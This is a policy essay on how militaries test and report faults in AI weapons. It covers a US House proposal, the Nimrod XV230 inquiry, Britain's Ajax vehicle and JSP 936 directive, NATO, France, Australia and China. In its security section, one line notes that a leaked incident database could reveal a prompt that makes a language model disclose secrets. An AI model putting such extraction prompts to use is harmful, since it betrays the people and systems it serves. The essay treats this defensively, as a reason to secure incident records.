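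A random audit could help estimate the total number of events, including those that go unreported. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of the drone's logs against what was really on the ground and find 20 false launchers, five of which operators had reported. That would mean operators report about a quarter of such errors, so 60 reports in a year would suggest about 240 events. With so small a sample, the real number could be anywhere from about 120 to 690, but that range is still much more useful than the count of 60, which is only a minimum.

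The department shouldn't rank units or companies by how many incidents they report. If it rewarded the unit with the fewest reports, units would learn to report less. A company that looks hard for faults and reports 20 of them may have a safer model than a competitor that reports two.

### Three weak points in the House proposal

The official who receives reports would answer to the Secretary, who has made fast adoption of AI a priority. The draft would even let the Secretary choose the head of an office that promotes AI for the role. An outside body can't ground a drone or order a retest, so an official inside the department does have an advantage. But the same official would have to win reporters' trust, judge how serious their reports are and arrange the response, all while working for a Secretary who may prefer not to hear about delays. If Congress doesn't want an outside body, it could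 at least let this official send views to the Secretary without anyone else's approval, as the testing office's director can, and require that the testing office get a copy of every report.

The second weakness is that the draft sorts cases by how widely the department must respond, without regard to how many people might die. It requires confirmed fixes before continued use only in department-wide cases. A fault that makes the drone mistake ambulances for tanks could be a programme-level case if only one Army programme uses the software, while an error in office software used everywhere could get the stricter treatment. An official who wants to avoid grounding a weapon also has a reason to classify its fault as programme-level.

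Even in a department-wide case, the confirmation covers only whether the measures in the plan, "if any", are in place. Installing a retrained model would meet that requirement even if the new model still mistook ambulances for tanks. The rule should require a retest after any fault that has killed someone or easily could have, regardless of how many programmes use the software.

A strict rule could also do harm. In 2003 it might have taken Patriot batteries out of service while Iraqi missiles were in the air. The draft contains no waiver for such an emergency. A senior official should be able to allow continued use by signing a written explanation with an expiry date and a warning to the crews. An open exception would be safer than quietly putting the fault in a lower group.

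The third weakness is the protection for people who report. The department may not punish someone "on the basis of that report alone". The phrase is sensibly meant to stop a soldier who fired recklessly from escaping discipline by filing a report first. But suppose a sergeant reports that an update has made the drone unreliable, and her commander then transfers her, citing both the report and some late paperwork. The transfer might be lawful under this section because the report was not the only basis for it, although she might still have a claim under existing whistleblower law. The legal test for federal civilian employees is better. Employees must show that their disclosure contributed to the decision, and the agency must then prove that it would have done the same without it.

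The promise also covers only retaliation by the department, so the section would not protect an engineer fired by a contractor for reporting a fault in the contractor's model. The section does not explicitly keep reporters' names secret, though it requires procedures to protect sensitive, proprietary and classified information. S. 4656 is weaker because it has no clause protecting the person who reports. The Senate Armed Services Committee would have GAO study the department's whistleblower protections and its use of non-disclosure agreements, which could show how much the existing laws help.

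### Cost, volume and security

Companies object first to the burden of reporting. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* calls the House definitions "incredibly broad" and warns that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if they have to report every weakness. Wiley Rein, the law firm that published it, writes for contractors, who would have to do some of the reporting, but the concern is reasonable. Test teams already record hundreds of faults in prototypes, and copying them into a second system would waste engineers' time. The new programme could take those records directly from the existing databases. Logs would cost more, since someone has to build the recording equipment and store the images, but testers need the same logs to judge each update.

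Over-reporting is a more serious problem. If 100 drones each falsely detect ten launchers a day, the official could receive 1,000 near-miss reports daily. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 21 people a full eight-hour shift. The report of the most dangerous error might wait behind hundreds of reports of a single repeated mistake. Raising the threshold for near misses would shorten the queue but discard early evidence of recurring problems like the one with Patriot. It would be better for the drones to count repeated errors automatically and for people to write one full report on each new kind of error in each version of the model. An error that could lead to a death would always need its own report.

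The security objection is the strongest, because a central database would list ways to defeat American AI. An intruder who copied it might learn about the camouflage net, a prompt that makes a language model reveal secrets, and the weather in which the drone misses tanks. The military can't put such material in a public database like NASA's, but it can keep reporters' names, technical details and warnings in separate systems so that one intrusion doesn't expose everything.

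Separation must not stop warnings from reaching troops, or one platoon may repeat a mistake that another reported the week before. Even a bare warning not to rely on the drone in snow should be sent over a secure network, because an enemy who read it could wait for snow to attack.

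## How do other countries and NATO arrange testing and reporting?

Britain has no counterpart to the Pentagon's testing office, which can delay full production of a major weapon by refusing to approve its test plan. British ministers don't have to give Parliament an independent verdict on a weapon before they buy it in quantity. Britain does have independent safety bodies, which it set up in response to a fatal aircraft fire in 2006. A safety regulator can intervene if the tank-spotting drone might fall on a village, but has little reason to object if the drone flies safely and misses half the tanks.

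### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, an ageing Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe as hot as 400 degrees. The fire began in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

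Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the danger to the aircraft's original design and to modifications from the 1960s onwards. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed nobody because people had come to see them as normal. The fault was decades old, and a careful search could have found it.

The ministry had paid for such a search when it asked BAE Systems, the manufacturer, to write the Nimrod's safety case. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, were still open or poorly controlled when the ministry accepted the work.

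The review concluded that BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, according to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The customer's officials could have asked, but they signed the work off during a PowerPoint session, and QinetiQ, their independent adviser, raised no alarm. Aircrew and engineers at the Nimrod's base did not help write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The Independent reported that the review also assigned "substantial responsibility" to the ministry.

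Haddon-Cave thought the format encouraged this kind of failure. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram with the claim "the system is safe" at the top and supporting evidence below. Someone who starts from that claim tends to look for support rather than hazards. He wanted the ministry to rename the documents "risk cases", keep them short, and write them in-house with the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He did not want to abolish safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. An inquiry into a British rail crash had made similar criticisms of safety cases in 2001, so the weakness was not limited to one company or aircraft.

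### Budget cuts and a dismissed warning

In 1998 a team from the RAF's flight safety inspectorate reviewed the Nimrod fleet. It reported low staffing, declining experience and a force trying to get "a quart out of a pint pot". In the notes of a meeting that September, the team's concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Both quotations appear in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the chapter on the ministry's organisation in Haddon-Cave's review.

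A defence review in the same year had begun a long period of savings. The ministry's budget fell by 3 per cent between 2000 and 2003, and its logistics organisation, which looked after aircraft in service, had to cut its costs by 20 per cent in about five years. A former senior officer told the Nimrod Review that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget". Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the Nimrod's workload, and delays to its replacement kept it flying longer than planned.

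The ministry also dismantled much of its safety organisation. It abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and ended full airworthiness audits. The flight safety inspectorate that had produced the 1998 warning disappeared too. When the ministry removed a tier of senior officers from the airworthiness chain, the head of the Nimrod project team felt "abandoned".

Haddon-Cave called these pressures a significant causal factor in the loss of XV230. He was judging with hindsight, and the pressures did not cause the design flaw that placed a hot pipe near the fuel. But the 1998 warning, given eight years before the crash, described the same conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands that he later found. The case is also a useful precedent for judging the American cuts of 2025, because the harm took years to appear and the savings would have looked successful in the meantime.

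### The regulators that followed

The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority on 1 April 2010 to combine its regulators for aircraft equipment, flying and airspace. The MAA External Audit Panel, which checked whether the ministry had carried out Haddon-Cave's recommendations, noted that a three-star officer ran the authority and reported to the permanent under secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant. The regulator therefore did not answer to the people who bought or flew aircraft. The ministry departed from Haddon-Cave's plan in one respect, by keeping the officials who release each type of aircraft for use inside the individual services.

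In 2015 Britain's Ministry of Defence combined its aviation regulator, its accident investigators and its regulators for land, sea, explosives and nuclear safety in a new Defence Safety Authority. The authority can restrict or prohibit an unsafe activity, and its director general can order an inquiry into a serious accident. The authority publishes many of the inquiry reports after removing sensitive passages. Unlike the American testing office, which exists by law, the authority gets its independence from a charter issued by the defence secretary. A minister could therefore weaken it without a vote in Parliament.

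Reporting works best in aviation. If an air traffic controller sees the drone pass a few metres from a helicopter, the controller files a Defence Air Safety Occurrence Report in a database that the services share. Safety staff grade the event, investigate it and recommend changes. A "duty holder", a commander who is personally accountable for risks to life, then decides what to do. The regulator can search reports from many units for patterns. People who don't trust their own unit can report confidentially.

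That is a better system for near misses than the American mishap instruction, which only asks units to consider recording them. But it exists to keep flying safe, so if the drone flies perfectly but labels a civilian lorry a missile launcher, the operator may not think of the error as an air safety occurrence.

The regulator has also been slow to secure independent checks of safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA RI 2022 05* (2022), issued 13 years after Haddon-Cave's review, asked those responsible for aircraft to submit outline plans for obtaining independent assurance, and gave them until September 2024 to make the change. The authority's draft rule, *NPA 25 34*, would require a completely new airworthiness safety report at least every five years and after any major design change, but only an addendum for smaller changes. If the regulator did not treat retraining as a major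 change, a drone whose software was retrained every three months could go through 20 versions before it needed a new report.

### Ajax, a vehicle that made its crews ill

The Army's Ajax armoured vehicle is an example of how the reformed system handles ground equipment. Soldiers testing it reported noise and vibration problems, and the first reports reached the ministry in December 2018, according to Janes (2021). The ministry's own scientists warned that nobody had independently assured the vehicle's safety, because the calculations came from its manufacturer, General Dynamics. Officials repeatedly failed to act on warnings from soldiers and expert advisers.

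Independence was weak inside the programme too. A Ministry of Defence review described how the Army's own portfolio office carried out assurance reviews of a vehicle the Army wanted. *The Ajax programme* (2022), a National Audit Office report to Parliament, found that the ministry had received 26 vehicles, missed two dates for bringing them into service and still not solved the noise and vibration problems. A later UK Parliament committee report on defence buying found "an inconsistent approach to safety" and very poor accountability.

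The Army eventually declared Ajax operational, but in November 2025, 30 soldiers reported symptoms during an exercise. Markson (2026), in *MoD planning 'phased approach' to Ajax restart*, reports that the ministry stopped using the vehicles for training and halted all trials in December after another soldier was injured. Army Technology reported that production continued unchanged.

Pollard (2026), the defence procurement minister, told the UK Parliament in April that the Army's safety investigators had found a combination of causes. According to a later statement to Parliament, the investigators and a panel of 51 experts agreed that Ajax was safe if crews operated and maintained it within certain limits. They may be right, but ministers also ordered a further review of how Ajax came to be declared ready. Before that declaration, an independent operational tester would have examined whether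 the vehicle was ready, and might have asked whether ordinary crews could keep within those limits on a real exercise.

### What the British AI directive requires

Britain's main rules for military AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. Unlike the Pentagon's testing manual, it covers language models as well as target recognition, but it excludes search engines and low-risk office tools.

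Every use of AI gets a risk rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and the rating determines who must approve the use. An organisation such as the Army can approve minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to defence-wide committees. The most serious risks go to the second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

The rating measures the risk that remains if safeguards are "in place and working as intended". If they don't work that well, a dangerous system could be sent to an official who is too junior. Suppose the drone's software labels two civilian lorries in every 100 as launchers, and the project team assumes that operators will catch nine of every ten errors. Two lorries in every 1,000 would then be at risk of attack. If tired operators catch only half the errors, ten would be. Patriot's developers made a similar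 assumption about their operators and never tested it.

The technical requirements are stricter. A separate team must verify a model on data that its developers did not use to train or tune it. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new. Where AI replaces people or older software, the ministry allows teams to argue that it need only be as safe as what it replaces. To support that argument, someone must measure the old system's error rate.

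JSP 936 also requires that if an AI system in use behaves outside acceptable limits, the ministry take it out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The American House proposal would require confirmed fixes before continued use, but only for department-wide problems. The British rule is broader, but it doesn't specify who makes the decision, and it works only if that person hears about the behaviour. The directive sets no deadline for reporting AI incidents and creates no central register of them.

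Under the directive, each major defence organisation must appoint a responsible AI senior officer and send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement, backed by evidence that auditors could check. The directive also recommends, but does not require, an independent ethics check for large or risky projects. Its cover note describes many of the directive's requirements as an "ideal end state", because the tools needed to meet them were still in development.

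### How well does the directive work?

No outside body appears to have published a full audit of JSP 936. The best official evidence is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the first year of the senior officers' statements. The ministry calls its progress "formative". All the statements listed a shortage of qualified people as the biggest difficulty. Over half of the organisations had introduced training and guidance on AI ethics.

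These officers make sure that others have procedures for testing and certification, but do not test or certify anything themselves. An organisation with tidy procedures and no competent testers could therefore still produce a respectable statement. Haddon-Cave likewise criticised safety audits for examining process and not substance. The ministry is also judging its own work in its summary, which gives no error rates, describes no incidents, and refers to recommendations without listing them. It has not generally released the directive's second part, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk.

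Outside researchers have found practical gaps. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the ministry's standard contract terms cover patents and technical documents but not training data or model weights. Without rights to these, British testers may be unable to examine a model or keep it running if the supplier leaves the market. The ministry's AI Model Arena, a promising environment for testing models in realistic missions and against attacks, was still a pilot without permanent funding. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that several factors limit both the supply of outside assurance and the demand for it. A June 2026 review of the directive by Cockburn and Farrow, which appears in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, identified eight areas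 of difficulty, including managing evidence and how people work with AI.

Since April 2026 the ministry has had a three-month route for buying software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take six and a half years on average. CSIS wants each stage of a fast contract to produce evidence in proportion to the risk, and proposes a shorter approval route for routine retraining. Shorter approval is sensible for office software, but it would be risky for the drone unless testers still repeated the old tests.

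In June 2026 the defence secretary and the heads of the armed forces and of defence procurement wrote to all staff about AI. Their letter, the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), calls for adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries do and for providing frontier models at every level of classification as soon as possible. Its plans for testing are so far much less definite. The ministry promises to "explore" ways of rapidly testing any model for any task with the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. If that work succeeds, the ministry would have a tester that is part of neither the buyers nor the armed forces.

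### NATO's review board

NATO's defence ministers created the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, with members from the allied countries. Its first task was a certification standard to show whether an AI project follows the alliance's six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. The board aimed to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but the UK Ministry of Defence still described it as under development in JSP 936, published in November 2024.

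A common standard could save allies from repeating each other's tests, as a shared laboratory could for the American services. But each country decides what its own forces use, so the board can't keep a bad model out of service. Of the six principles, testers can measure reliability most directly, but a certificate would provide little information about it without a pass mark and a description of the test conditions.

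Until allies agree on a standard, Britain has to do its own checks on foreign AI. Under JSP 936, the responsible officer must be satisfied that an imported system meets British policy. That is hard to establish if the supplying country withholds its test results, as the Pentagon did with GAO's latest F-35 review.

### France, Australia and China

In France, the Direction générale de l'armement, which answers to the armed forces minister, both buys the weapons and runs the main test centres, an arrangement close to the one that American reformers wanted to end in 1983. Each service then tries out the equipment with its own specialists. Because the agency employs its own engineers and owns its ranges, it depends less on manufacturers' data than many American programme offices do, and it can refuse to accept equipment that fails. But an official who reports a serious fault may be criticising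 a colleague's purchase. In military aviation, France separates accident investigation from buying, and its investigators publish reports. In 2024 France created a ministerial agency for defence AI, but its main job is to develop and spread AI, not to judge it independently.

Australia has a central defence test and evaluation office, and the services have specialist test units. All of them belong to the defence organisation and advise the people who decide whether to accept equipment. No Australian law has the office report directly to the legislature, as the American director does. Parliament relies instead on the national auditor, which reviews the cost, schedule and progress of major projects every year. Those reviews can show that a drone is late or that its test programme has slipped, but the auditor doesn't test the drone itself.

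Far less is known about China's arrangements. The Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, oversees purchasing and testing. In 2024 the Communist Party expelled a former head of the department, Li Shangfu, for bribery. The case is a reason to be wary of favourable Chinese test results, though it doesn't show that anyone falsified a test of AI.

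Researchers outside China study its military AI mainly through purchasing notices, technical papers and state media. A notice can show that a unit wanted software to recognise ships, but not whether the unit received it or whether it worked. Technical papers usually report results on the researchers' own data, and state media show successful demonstrations far more often than failures. In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, China supported keeping weapons under human control but gave no testing method or acceptable error rate. China publishes nothing like the Pentagon's annual testing report, so outsiders cannot tell whether its army tests AI less than Western forces do, although people who want Western forces to shorten their tests often assume that it does.

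### The arrangements side by side

| Body | Answers to | Can it stop fielding? | Who hears of anomalies? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing office | The Secretary, with reports to Congress | It can delay full production of major programmes but has no veto | Test agencies and the office; Congress for major programmes | An annual report, harder to obtain since July 2026 |
| British Defence Safety Authority | The top of the ministry, outside the buying chain | Yes, on safety grounds | Units, duty holders and regulators | Many accident inquiries, with parts removed |
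| British responsible AI officers | Their own organisations, with a yearly statement to the ministry's centre | Unsafe AI must leave service, but the rule doesn't identify who decides | No central register | A summary without error rates |
| NATO review board | The allied governments | No | It has no known role in incidents | The principles, but little about the standard |
| French procurement agency | The armed forces minister | Yes, as the buyer | The agency and the services | Little about tests; accident reports in aviation |
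| Australian test office | Defence leaders | It advises those who decide | Projects and services | Little about tests; yearly audits of major projects |
| Chinese equipment department | The Central Military Commission | Probably | Unknown | Almost nothing |

The British regulators can stop people from using a dangerous machine, which the American director cannot do. But the director has a wider remit, because a report to Congress must cover whether a weapon works as well as whether it is safe to operate. For the drone that misses tanks under a camouflage net, the wider remit matters more, because the British regulators could ground the drone but would probably never run the test that exposed the fault. French engineers might well run it, but they would report the result to the agency that had chosen the drone.
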